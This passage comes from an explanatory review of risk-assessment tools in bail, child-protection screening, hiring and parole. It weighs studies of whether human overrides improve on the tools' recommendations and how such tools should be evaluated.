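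Both simulations found that the gap in Allegheny County was much smaller than the tool alone would have produced. The evidence that the gap shrank after the tool arrived is weaker, because the before-and-after studies conflict. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it shrank by 3.3 points, while Fogliato and colleagues found no change. But Fogliato and colleagues had data for only 17 months after the tool arrived, and their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of that size.

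Cheng and colleagues' figures show a fall of about 2 points, but this evidence is inconclusive. In their data, the share of children screened in rose sharply after the tool was introduced, but it fell in the other studies, so the periods before and after may not be comparable. Cheng and colleagues also warn that other policies changed at around the same time, and they do not credit the tool with the improvement.

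### Choices built into the tool

The gap that the tool alone would produce depends on choices by its designers and the county, not just on the families. Screeners and outside critics dispute several of those choices.

One design choice was to show only the highest prediction for the household. Because the first version made two predictions for each child, a family with four children had eight chances at a high score, while a family with one child had two. Dropping the prediction of new reports halved the number of chances, but larger families still have more.

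The screen showed low scores in green and high scores in red, and these colours led staff to treat the scores as recommendations. Cheng and colleagues found that staff read a score of 15 as "investigate", though the county never said it meant that. One screener wrongly believed that they "absolutely have to" screen in every high-risk report.

Critics also object to the use of records from public services, because poor families have more of them. The county replied that receiving public benefits, which the tool's first version counted, did not always raise a family's score. For 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families who received none. One supervisor pointed out that this does not fully answer the criticism, since families on benefits may also have more records from public mental health services or the courts.

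The designers' most important choice was to predict removal from home, a long-term outcome meant to balance screeners' focus on immediate danger. Staff complained that removal partly reflects the agency's own decisions, because only the agency can take a child away. The designers have also published research, cited by Cheng and colleagues, in which children with higher scores had higher rates of hospital treatment for injuries. This is better evidence than removals that the score reflects danger to children, but it does not show whether screeners who override the score are overlooking that danger or have seen something missing from the records.

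## Whether overrides are more accurate than the recommendations they replace

Allegheny County's records are not enough to determine whether screeners' overrides were wise, partly because the screeners and the tool predicted different things. Judges' bail decisions are easier to compare with a tool's recommendations where the law lets judges consider only the outcome the tool predicts. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and about 10% did better.

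The study covers 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court dates and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and releasing everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins.

Judges overrode 54% of the detention recommendations and 12% of the release recommendations. Because release recommendations were much more common, harsh overrides still outnumbered lenient ones, 3,784 to 3,142.

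Of the people judges released despite a detention recommendation, 29% committed misconduct, about twice the rate among people whose release the tool recommended. The higher rate doesn't show that releasing them was a mistake, because a judge can accept the tool's risk rating and still prefer to release more people than the tool recommends.

### One judge matched with the tool

Angelova and colleagues separate that preference from skill by comparing each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If *M* is the misconduct rate among the people a judge releases, and *M*ₛ is the rate the tool would produce by releasing the same number of people, the effect of the judge's discretion is

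Δ*M* = *M* − *M*ₛ.

A positive number means that the judge chose worse than the tool, and a negative number means that the judge chose better.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 128 commit misconduct. The tool's recommendations would have released about 845, so we lower its cut-off until it also releases 800. The judge is invented, but the table's rates for the tool and the lottery are the study's estimates for the city.

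| Who picks the 800 people to release | Cases of misconduct | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 128 | 16.0% |
| The tool | 104 | 13.0% |
| A lottery | 118 | 14.7% |

The judge's Δ*M* is 3 percentage points, or 24 extra cases of misconduct. The judge would have done better by choosing people at random.

A second judge agrees with the tool's ranking but thinks it releases too many people, so this judge jails the 45 riskiest people the tool would have released. This judge also releases 800 people, with 104 cases of misconduct, and has a Δ*M* of zero. The overrides come only from a preference for fewer releases, so the method does not count them as errors. A third judge who spots real warning signs that the tool misses might release 800 people with 92 cases, for a Δ*M* of −1.5 points.

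### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

The tool would release some people whom the judge jailed, which raises the selective labels problem again. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, the researchers get around it by comparing judges who see similar defendants, because a rota largely decides who hears each case. Their method has four steps:

1. Take all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off. The tool would release every one of them, so the number needed is their misconduct rate if they all went free.
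2. For each judge, work out the share of these defendants who were released and the misconduct rate among those who were.
3. Plot the judges as points, draw a line through them and extend it to a release rate of 100%. If judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 12.5%, the line reaches 13% when everyone is free.
4. Repeat for other cut-offs. In this city, the tool's estimated misconduct rate rises from 11.5% when it releases 69% of defendants to 14.7% when it releases everyone.

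The method allows judges to rank defendants differently, which suits a study of differences in skill. It assumes that extending the line gives accurate estimates. Many judges release nearly everyone in the low-scoring groups, so the line doesn't have to be extended far for those groups.

Luck also affects each judge's misconduct rate. In the raw figures, 76% of judges did worse than the tool. Correcting for luck raises the estimate to 90%, with a standard error of 6 points. The share rises because most judges are only somewhat worse than the tool, so good luck can easily make a judge look better than the tool.

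On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's recommendations would have at the same release rate, an increase of about 15%. Replacing the city's simple checklist with a more sophisticated model that used the same facts would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points.

### Worse than the tool, but perhaps not worse than chance

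Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery, but this result is much less secure than the finding that most did worse than the tool. Its standard error is 14 points, and it changes a great deal with the method and the group of defendants:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
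| A curve instead of a straight line in step 3 | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Defendants charged with a felony | 78% | 14% |

Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The study estimates that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Together, these figures imply that the jailed defendants would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, well below that of the people released.

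That is surprising, because the jailed defendants had higher scores. If they had behaved like released defendants with the same recommendation, about 20% would have committed misconduct. The true misconduct rate for all defendants would then be about 16.7%, at the edge of the estimate's 95% confidence interval, and the average judge would do better than the lottery.

If the people jailed against the tool's advice had behaved just like the low-risk people who were released, the tool would still have outperformed the judges by about 1.5 points. The judges as a group could have matched the tool only by being very good at spotting danger it had missed. About 28% of the people they jailed against its advice would have had to commit misconduct if released, twice the rate among the low-risk people who were released.

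### Overrides that depended on money

Jailed defendants could have been safer than their scores suggest, because many stayed in jail only for lack of money. Angelova and colleagues count defendants as released if they got out before trial and as detained otherwise, whatever the judge had ordered. Of the defendants who got out even though the tool recommended detention, 82% did so by paying money bail.

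A judge can agree with the tool and still be recorded as overriding it. Suppose a judge sets bail at $50,000 for a high-risk man, expecting him to stay in jail, but his family raises the usual 10% deposit. His release is recorded as a lenient override. If the same judge sets bail at $2,000 for a low-risk woman, expecting her to go home, and she can't find $200, her detention is recorded as a harsh override.

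The researchers treat high money bail as a decision to detain and low bail as a decision to release. If a judge misjudges what a defendant can afford, they count that as the judge's error. This is a fair way to evaluate the court, since it has failed if a dangerous person pays bail and goes free, whoever is at fault. But it means that some of the measured gap reflects defendants' savings rather than judges' opinions of their risk.

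### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues compared stronger and weaker judges by putting the 43 who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the tool in one group and the other 19 in a "high-skill" group. The high-skill group is much larger than 10% of judges because it includes many whose results were unclear. On average, its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the tool's, while the other group's was 3.5 points higher.

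Luck explains only part of the difference between judges. Sorting people by their results always exaggerates how much they differ, because some were just lucky. But when the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges whose earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point higher, relative to the tool, had a rate about 0.7 points higher in their later cases.

The better judges did not override significantly less often than the others. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group. The only exception was for former police officers, who were 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group. Their defendants' misconduct rates, relative to the tool, were about 2.5 points higher than those of other judges' defendants.

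Both groups also treated the facts that the tool uses in much the same way. At every score, their release rates were nearly identical. To see what was left, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts, and estimated how the judges would have done if they had always followed their own usual pattern:

| Misconduct compared with the tool, in percentage points | Better judges | Other judges |
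|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Departures from the usual pattern | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| Total | −1.5 | +3.5 |

The better judges made better decisions when they departed from their own habits, while the other judges made worse ones. Kleinberg and colleagues had found in New York that a model of judges' decisions outperformed the judges, and the same was true for most judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

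The researchers attribute the difference to information that the tool lacks, and the way judges respond to details in the report they receive gives some support for this. Among defendants with the same score and record, the weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release people with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for the better judges, although such an address does little to predict misconduct. The weaker judges also responded less to a charge of violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

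But these facts explain very little of the gap. When the researchers added the report's extra details to their model, the better judges' unexplained advantage stayed at about 1.7 points. This is puzzling because judges in this city usually decide from the report before the hearing starts, and the hearing lasts less than five minutes. The better judges may be noticing details of the charges that aren't captured by the researchers' categories.

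These judges may instead be better at choosing release conditions than at predicting who is risky. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial, 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, and 10 points less likely to set money bail. If a drug user stays out of trouble because a judge sent him to treatment, the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge releases falls, even if the judge is no better than the tool at telling who is risky. The study treats a defendant's risk as fixed, so it would count this as better prediction.

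The two groups also reacted differently to alarming cases. After weaker judges heard a case in which someone released before trial had been arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or rape, their release rate in unrelated cases was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases. The difference between the groups narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

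Across all judges, the drop in release rates was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. It mainly affected people whom the tool rated low-risk, and misconduct among those released did not measurably fall. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they set money bail. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, and less to demographic factors, mainly race. With so few judges, these answers are suggestive at most.

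### Hiring managers and parole officers

Hiring managers who overrule a test seem to have much the same problem as most bail judges. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. An earlier version of the paper reports that 131 locations began using the test at different times and that workers hired with it stayed about 15% longer.

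Employers never find out how rejected applicants would have done, just as courts never find out what jailed defendants would have done if released. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers who had similar pools of applicants. Those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires on average. If managers had mostly overruled it because they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have ended up with better hires.

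The evidence is less direct than in the bail study because applicants were not assigned to managers by anything like a court rota. A manager at a site with awkward shifts might overrule the test more often to fill vacancies and also lose workers faster. In 2015 Hoffman and colleagues concluded that firms could improve their workforce by limiting managers' discretion, but the abstract of the published article is more cautious. Judges in the bail study who overrode more often also tended to do worse, by about 2 points for each extra 10 points in the override rate, though that could be chance.

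Parole officers in Georgia seem to do better at first. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studies people released on parole from 2013 to 2015. A tool scored them from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10. Officers could choose a stricter or more lenient level. The study covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off between levels.

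| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 6,157 | 62% |
| Stricter than the tool | 1,254 | 55% |
| More lenient than the tool | 941 | 63% |

After adjusting for people's backgrounds, the researchers found that stricter overrides were associated with rearrest rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower, while lenient overrides were associated with no clear change. They conclude that officers improve on the tool's recommendations by tightening supervision where it helps and relaxing it where it isn't needed.

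The data don't establish whether overrides are more accurate than the recommendations they replace. The people whom officers supervised more strictly were more often violent offenders, but they were also older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crimes, both of which usually go with less rearrest. They might have been rearrested less often under any level of supervision. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers pick people they expect to reoffend and that the true benefit is therefore even larger than estimated, but their estimate shrinks from 8 points to 5 as they account for more of these differences. They describe the assignment of officers to parolees as random, but their main comparison is between parolees who did and did not get an override, and officers did not choose whom to override at random.

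Even if the stricter overrides did reduce rearrests, that would not show that the officers predicted better than the tool. Closer supervision may help almost anyone, in which case assigning the extra places at random would have worked as well. Powell works for the Georgia department whose officers the study assesses.

### Mistakes or other aims

In both the bail and the hiring studies, decision-makers can look like bad forecasters when they have another legitimate aim. A judge may accurately assess a defendant as risky but release her because she is the only carer for two small children. The release still raises the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge releases.

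Angelova and colleagues respond to this partly by pointing to the law, which forbids bail judges in the city to pursue other aims. The same test would be hard to interpret in Virginia, where sentencing judges could legitimately be lenient to young people. Because judges don't always follow the law, the researchers also check for the other aims that seem most likely.

- Judges might care more about serious crimes than about missed court dates. Counting only violent arrests, 94% of judges did worse than the tool. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society gives 91%.
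- Judges might favour certain groups. If leniency to the young explained the results, it should disappear in a comparison of young defendants with each other. Among defendants aged 25 or under, 84% of judges still did worse. The share was at least 74% in every group tested by race, age, education and charge.
- Judges might give up some accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of them had a smaller gap than the tool in the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Judges in the better group tended to have smaller gaps, so accuracy and fairness do not seem to conflict.

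The last result, the link between fairness and accuracy, is the weakest because it disappears when the researchers use each judge's estimated performance instead of sorting judges into two groups. None of the checks covers an aim that depends on facts missing from the records, such as the two small children.

A judge may override a tool because of extra knowledge, a different aim, a mistake or fear of blame, and the bail data separate these reasons only in part:

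| Reason for the override | What the comparison does with it |
|---|---|
| The judge knows something useful | Lowers the judge's misconduct rate, but so would well-chosen conditions of release |
| The judge wants to release more or fewer people | Removes it, by matching the release rate |
| The judge has another aim for some defendants | Counts it as error, unless the aim follows a recorded trait such as age or race |
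| The judge misreads the risk | Counts it as error |
| The judge fears blame in every case | Removes it, since the judge simply releases fewer people |
| The judge fears blame in certain cases | Counts it as error |

The last two rows bear on why some judges became harsher after hearing about a violent crime. Misjudgement seems a more likely reason than fear of bad publicity, because fearful judges should be most careful with high-risk defendants, and the change mainly affected low-risk ones. But judges were already detaining many of the high-risk defendants, so this is not conclusive.

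The results are also averages, so a judge with a poor record may still have made some excellent overrides, but the data can't show which ones.

### Who should be allowed to override

The simplest response is to limit overrides for everyone. Estimates from the mid-Atlantic city imply that banning them entirely would cut misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points if the court moved the cut-off to keep the release rate the same.

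A city could also limit only lenient or only harsh overrides. Over the period of the study, stopping lenient overrides would have kept about 3,100 more people in jail and prevented roughly 900 of them from committing misconduct. Stopping harsh overrides would have freed about 3,800 people. By the study's estimates, around 10% of them would have committed misconduct, though that figure depends on the same uncertain line as the comparison with a lottery. A city that wants a smaller jail population would start by limiting harsh overrides. Either rule would also have to cover money bail, or judges could jail people by setting bail they can't pay.

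Limiting overrides for everyone also prevents the helpful ones. Allegheny County's screeners often caught scores that were wrong because of a software fault. A ban on overrides would have left those errors in place and roughly doubled the racial gap in investigations.

Angelova and colleagues argue that no single policy on overrides suits everyone, because people differ so much in skill. However, letting only the better judges override would reduce misconduct only slightly more than making every judge follow the tool. Misconduct would fall by about 2.7 points if only the 43 weaker judges, who handled 79% of the cases, had to follow it, compared with 2.4 points if every judge did. The true difference is probably even smaller, since some of the 19 better judges were just lucky.

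It would also be difficult to pick which judges should be allowed to override the tool. The average judge in the study released about 500 people in three and a half years. With so few cases, chance can move a judge's misconduct rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between judges and the tool. According to the study, its estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges. Experience does not predict which judges do better, and a rule against former police officers would penalise many of them for their group's average performance. A firm or agency with thousands of decisions per person could rank its staff more reliably, and it could change their duties more easily than a legislature could change a judge's.

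Teaching the weaker judges might be more practical. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges to ignore race and to consider what a defendant can pay before setting money bail, and giving them regular feedback on released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. They also suggest adding the facts that good judges use to the tool. These ideas are reasonable, but they are drawn from differences between judges, the study did not test them, and most of the better judges' advantage remains unexplained. Feedback only on released defendants who did badly could also make judges harsher, because they would never see which jailed defendants would have done well.

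Requiring people to give reasons for overrides is the mildest option, and its effect depends on who reads the reasons. Overrides were much rarer under Allegheny County's high-risk default, where a supervisor must approve an override, than in Kentucky, where judges could simply say "flight risk". The two places differ in many other ways, but a reason is clearly harder to give when somebody checks it.

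This evidence shows how often people override recommendations, not whether their overrides are more accurate. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a theoretical paper, analyses what happens when people see a recommendation as the default and find it hard to depart from. A judge may then hesitate to overrule a high-risk rating even with good grounds. Albright's finding that recommendations seem to change the consequences a judge faces for a decision suggests this danger is real. Requiring reasons makes every override harder, and improves accuracy only if it discourages bad overrides more than good ones.

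Requiring judges to write down their reasons might make overrides more accurate when the grounds are easy to state. A judge can easily record, and others can check, that a defendant has a place in a treatment programme starting on Monday, but would be embarrassed to write "I didn't like his manner." A court that kept these reasons could later compare them with what happened to the defendants it released, and learn which were reliable. The rule also needs to cover both harsher and more lenient overrides, whereas Virginia's paperwork discourages only those that keep people out of jail.

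## How to evaluate a tool and its users as one system

Most of the comparisons so far relied on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. A randomised trial avoids part of that problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for comparing the decisions of a person alone, a person with a tool and a tool alone. They applied it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

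### Two kinds of error

The method starts from whether a defendant would be arrested again if released on a signature, without a deposit. A judge makes a false negative error by granting a signature release to someone who is then arrested again, and a false positive error by setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again after a signature release.

If FN and FP are the shares of all cases that end in each error, the loss from a way of deciding is

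Loss = FN + ℓ × FP,

where ℓ is the harm of one unnecessary cash bail compared with one release that leads to a new arrest. When ℓ is 1, the loss is simply the share of decisions that are wrong.

The choice of ℓ strongly affects when cash bail is the better option. If a defendant has a chance *p* of a new arrest, a signature release has an expected loss of *p* and cash bail has an expected loss of ℓ(1 − *p*), so cash bail is better only if *p* is greater than ℓ/(1 + ℓ). With equal weights (ℓ = 1), that threshold is 50%, and few defendants reach it. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 29% of the people whom judges released against the tool's advice committed misconduct. At that level of risk, cash bail reduces the expected loss only if ℓ is below about 0.4.

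Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is limited because it is based only on what would happen after a signature release. If a defendant would commit a new crime with or without cash bail, the measure counts cash bail as the correct decision, even though it would not prevent the crime.

### What a trial can measure exactly

Suppose a trial has 1,000 cases in which the judge sees the tool's advice and 1,000 in which the judge does not:

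| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, new arrest | 140 | 125 |
| Released on a signature, no new arrest | 560 | 555 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

False negatives fall from 14.0% to 12.5% of cases. Nobody can count the false positives, because the records don't show how many of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature.

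We can calculate the change in false positives even though the total in each group is unknown. Because advice was assigned at random, both groups should contain the same number of people who would have no new arrest if released. With advice, the judge released 5 fewer of these people, so 5 more must have received cash bail, which is a rise in false positives of 0.5 percentage points.

The advice therefore changes the loss by −1.5 + 0.5ℓ percentage points. In this example, it reduces the loss if an unnecessary cash bail is less than three times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest.

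The calculation requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if the judge told a defendant about a high score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. Advice in one case must also leave the judge's decisions in other cases unchanged. To make that more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest during the trial.

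### Why the tool alone is harder to judge

No court in the trial let the tool decide, but researchers can work out what it would have recommended in every case. Here are the 1,000 invented cases without advice again, divided by what the tool would have recommended:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases | Outcome after a signature release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature release | Signature release | 550 | Known, but the decision is the same |
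| Cash bail | Cash bail | 230 | Unknown, but the decision is the same |
| Cash bail | Signature release | 150 | 40 new arrests, 110 with none |
| Signature release | Cash bail | 70 | Unknown |

Only the cases in the last two rows affect whether the tool does better or worse than the judge. In the 150 cases where the tool is harsher, it would have avoided 40 false negatives and added 110 false positives, for 70 more errors. In the 70 cases where it is more lenient, its effect could have ranged from correcting 70 unnecessary cash bails to releasing 70 people who were all arrested again.

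The tool would have made between 0 and 140 more errors in total than the judge. It would certainly have imposed unnecessary cash bail in 40 to 110 more cases. It could have made anywhere from 40 fewer false negatives to 30 more, so the data don't show whether the tool or the judge makes fewer of them.

These bounds are wide when the tool often recommends release for people the judge gives cash bail. In the real trial, this happened in only 70 of the 948 cases where the judge saw the advice. Having two randomised groups narrows the bounds further, because outcomes that can't be observed in one group can be observed in the other.

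### What happened in Dane County

The published results are interim and cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The defendant was arrested again in 25% of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the tool's recommendation made no significant difference to false negatives, false positives or the share of wrong decisions. They also found no significant difference when they analysed men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately.

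Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, which left little room for a difference. If the advice only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about 1 decision in 18, so the share of wrong decisions could have fallen by at most 5.6 points. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would usually detect a change in a 25% arrest rate only if it were at least 5 or 6 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but can't rule out a modest one.

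Following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The estimates were generally too uncertain to show which would have produced more false negatives. The judge's decisions without the tool were clearly preferable when ℓ was at least 1.78. At lower values the comparison was ambiguous, and the tool alone was not clearly preferable at any value the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

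Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should see the recommendation. The best rule they found would show it only when the scores for missed court dates and new arrests were both fairly high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. That rule would have reduced wrong decisions by only about 1 percentage point.

### Why a tool can lose in Wisconsin and win elsewhere

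In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool did better than about 90% of judges. The two results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the studies addressed different questions.

Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's cut-off until it released as many people as each judge did. The Dane County comparison kept the county's own cut-off. In the cases where the judge saw the tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail in 35% and the judge set it in 26%. Even a tool that ranks defendants well will produce more unnecessary cash bail if local officials attach that recommendation to too many scores. The Dane County result is therefore evidence against the recommendations, but only weak evidence against the scores behind them.

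The Dane County trial also had only one judge, who may simply be a good one. The mid-Atlantic study had 62, some of whom did better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues filled in missing outcomes by extending a line drawn through the judges' results, while the Dane County method gives a range of possible results. The range is more trustworthy but often can't show which side did better.

A court could learn more by applying both methods to one trial. It could adjust the tool's cut-off until the tool and the judge set cash bail equally often, and then calculate the bounds. Any remaining difference would come from which defendants each selected for cash bail.

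### Fewer injuries in a Colorado county

The best evidence that a tool can help people without replacing them comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They read out the caller's account and looked up the family's history. In half the trial, they could also see a risk score from 1 to 20, which estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years. The score summarised records that the team could mostly look up themselves, and it did not use the current allegation. The team could ignore the score, and investigators did not see it.

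Grimon and Mills randomised by family, so a family whose score was hidden the first time stayed in the group without scores if someone reported it again. Randomising each report instead would have made the two groups harder to compare, because the families with the most reports would probably have had scores shown for some reports and hidden for others.

The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills judged success using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report, rather than later removals.

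| Hospital outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent or emergency admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits related to substance exposure per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1% on a combined index of harm | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

*The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.*

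The average on the combined index also fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). All six kinds of hospital visit in the index became less common, so the decline is less likely to be due to chance than it would seem from any one row of the table.

The evidence is still not overwhelming. Taken alone, the fall in injuries just misses the usual standard for significance, and Grimon and Mills reported it as 29% in an earlier version of the paper. They chose the six outcomes before the trial, but not how to combine them. The striking result for the worst 1% amounts to about 20 children. The number of investigations did not change, so if only investigations protected children, the average benefit of each one must have risen by about 0.17 standard deviations (0.05 divided by the 30% of children investigated). That is a large increase. For comparison, children who entered foster care scored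 0.46 standard deviations worse on the index than other children.

### How staff used the score

When the teams could see the score, they investigated different children within the same range of scores, but they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Among children they chose not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score than without it, though this estimate is imprecise. Investigators discovered injuries in about 11% of the children the teams did investigate, up from 6% without the score. Both changes suggest that the teams became better at choosing whom to investigate.

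In their discussion notes, teams with access to the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention custody or other children in the family. They were also about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", which relate the current report to the family's history. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff the work of piecing together old records, so they could pay more attention to what the caller had just said.

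That explanation also fits the finding that the reduction in harm occurred almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those with uncertain wording in the notes. But the differences in wording are small, and the researchers chose which words to count. They also can't rule out that any prompt to think about family history would have worked as well as a number from 1 to 20. A trial could test this by including a third group in which staff see a plain summary of the history.

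To test whether the county would have done better by following the score, Grimon and Mills simulated a policy of investigating the same number of children, starting with those who had the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, this policy did not clearly outperform staff who could see the score. It would also have investigated Hispanic and low-income children more often than staff did.

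The researchers then asked whether a rule requiring staff to investigate very high scores would have helped. When staff did not have the tool, children who scored 20 and were not investigated later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, compared with only 0.1 when staff had the tool. The rule would have helped much more without the tool, because staff who saw the score were already finding many of the children in danger.

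The trial is part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build Allegheny County's tool. However, because the trial used random assignment and hospital records, its main result depends less on the researchers' choices than the result of a before-and-after study would.

### Adding up the effect, one score band at a time

The results from courts and child protection are easier to compare if we split a tool's effect into parts. Divide the cases into bands by risk score. The effect of introducing the tool on an outcome such as injuries is then

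Effect = Σ *w*(*b*) × Δ*d*(*b*) × *t*(*b*).

For each band *b*, *w* is the band's share of all cases, Δ*d* is how much the tool changes the rate of a decision, and *t* is the effect of that decision on the outcome. Σ means adding up the results for all the bands.

Here is an invented county where a new tool leads staff to investigate fewer low-scoring families and more high-scoring ones:

| Score band | Share of reports | Change in investigation rate | Effect of an investigation on the chance of serious injury | Change in injuries per 1,000 reports |
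|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | −4 points | −1 point | +0.2 |
| Middle | 30% | 0 points | −3 points | 0 |
| High | 20% | +10 points | −8 points | −1.6 |
| All | 100% | | | −1.4 |

Testing the model alone can show what share of cases falls in each band and that injuries are more common where scores are high. It does not measure the change in decisions. If staff ignore the score, the third column is all zeros and the tool prevents no injuries, however well it predicts them.

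The test also does not measure the effect of an investigation. Children in high-scoring families may suffer many injuries that an investigation would not prevent, for instance because a caseworker already visits the family.

The third column also shows the effect of fading. If the rise in investigations of high-scoring families shrinks from 10 points to 2, the tool prevents only about 0.1 injuries per 1,000 reports instead of 1.4, even though the model hasn't changed.

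The Colorado trial shows that the formula needs one refinement. The investigation rate there barely changed at any score, so the simple sum would predict almost no effect. But staff can also swap one family for another within a band. Suppose they stop investigating 10 high-scoring families for whom a visit would cut the chance of injury by 1 point, and start investigating 10 for whom it would cut the chance by 15 points. The investigation rate is the same as before, yet 1.4 fewer injuries are likely. To include such swaps, replace Δ*d* × *t* with

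*u* × *t*ᵤ − *v* × *t*ᵥ,

where *u* is the share of the band that staff newly investigate, *v* is the share they stop investigating, and each *t* is the effect of an investigation on that group.

A tool can therefore be useful even when decisions often depart from its score. Evaluators who looked only at how closely decisions followed the score would have dismissed the Colorado tool.

### Similar tools with different results

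Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a very similar tool in another large county in the western United States. Both tools predict removal within two years, leave out the current allegation, and have an AUC of about 0.76, so a test of the models alone would hardly distinguish them.

In this county, a technical limitation meant that staff could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan compared the two sets of meetings using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. They found only small changes in decisions, mostly in the first months, yet they report that the score alone would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did.

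The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. Morning and afternoon meetings handled somewhat different cases, and records from before the tool was in use did not reliably show which meeting handled a report. The draft also describes the change for low-risk families inconsistently. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a similar model would produce the Colorado results at every agency that installs one.

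*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer trial, which randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score for 4,752 children's referrals over 14 months. As a designer would expect, supervisors who saw the score used foster care and services more often for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

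Supervisors in Northampton County changed the decision rate at high scores, while staff in Colorado changed which children they chose within each range of scores. Both trials found better outcomes, but later reports are a less convincing measure than injuries. A child in foster care has fewer chances to be reported again from home, so part of the fall in reports could occur without any child becoming safer.

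### What an evaluation should report

The sum over score bands suggests what a court or agency needs to know before it can say that a tool works:

- What people decided before they had the tool, or still decide in a comparison group without it. Without this baseline, evaluators may credit the tool with decisions that staff would have made anyway.
- How often decisions match the tool's advice in each score band and for each user. An average adherence rate can hide selective overrides, or a few people who account for most of the overrides.
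- Effects on each group of people whom the tool scores, including both changes in decisions and changes in outcomes. A tool can narrow a gap in investigations without narrowing a gap in injuries.
- What happened later, using records from outside the agency if possible.
- Results for separate periods, continuing long enough to show whether the effect fades, as it did in Kentucky.

An evaluation should also give the range of effects it can't rule out. The Colorado trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals, so a finding of no significant effect is very weak evidence that the score didn't change them.

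Each person handles few cases, so agencies may do better to report how much users vary overall than to rank named individuals. They can also measure adherence more precisely than later outcomes, because adherence is known as soon as someone decides and the outcomes are rarer.

### Newer AI models

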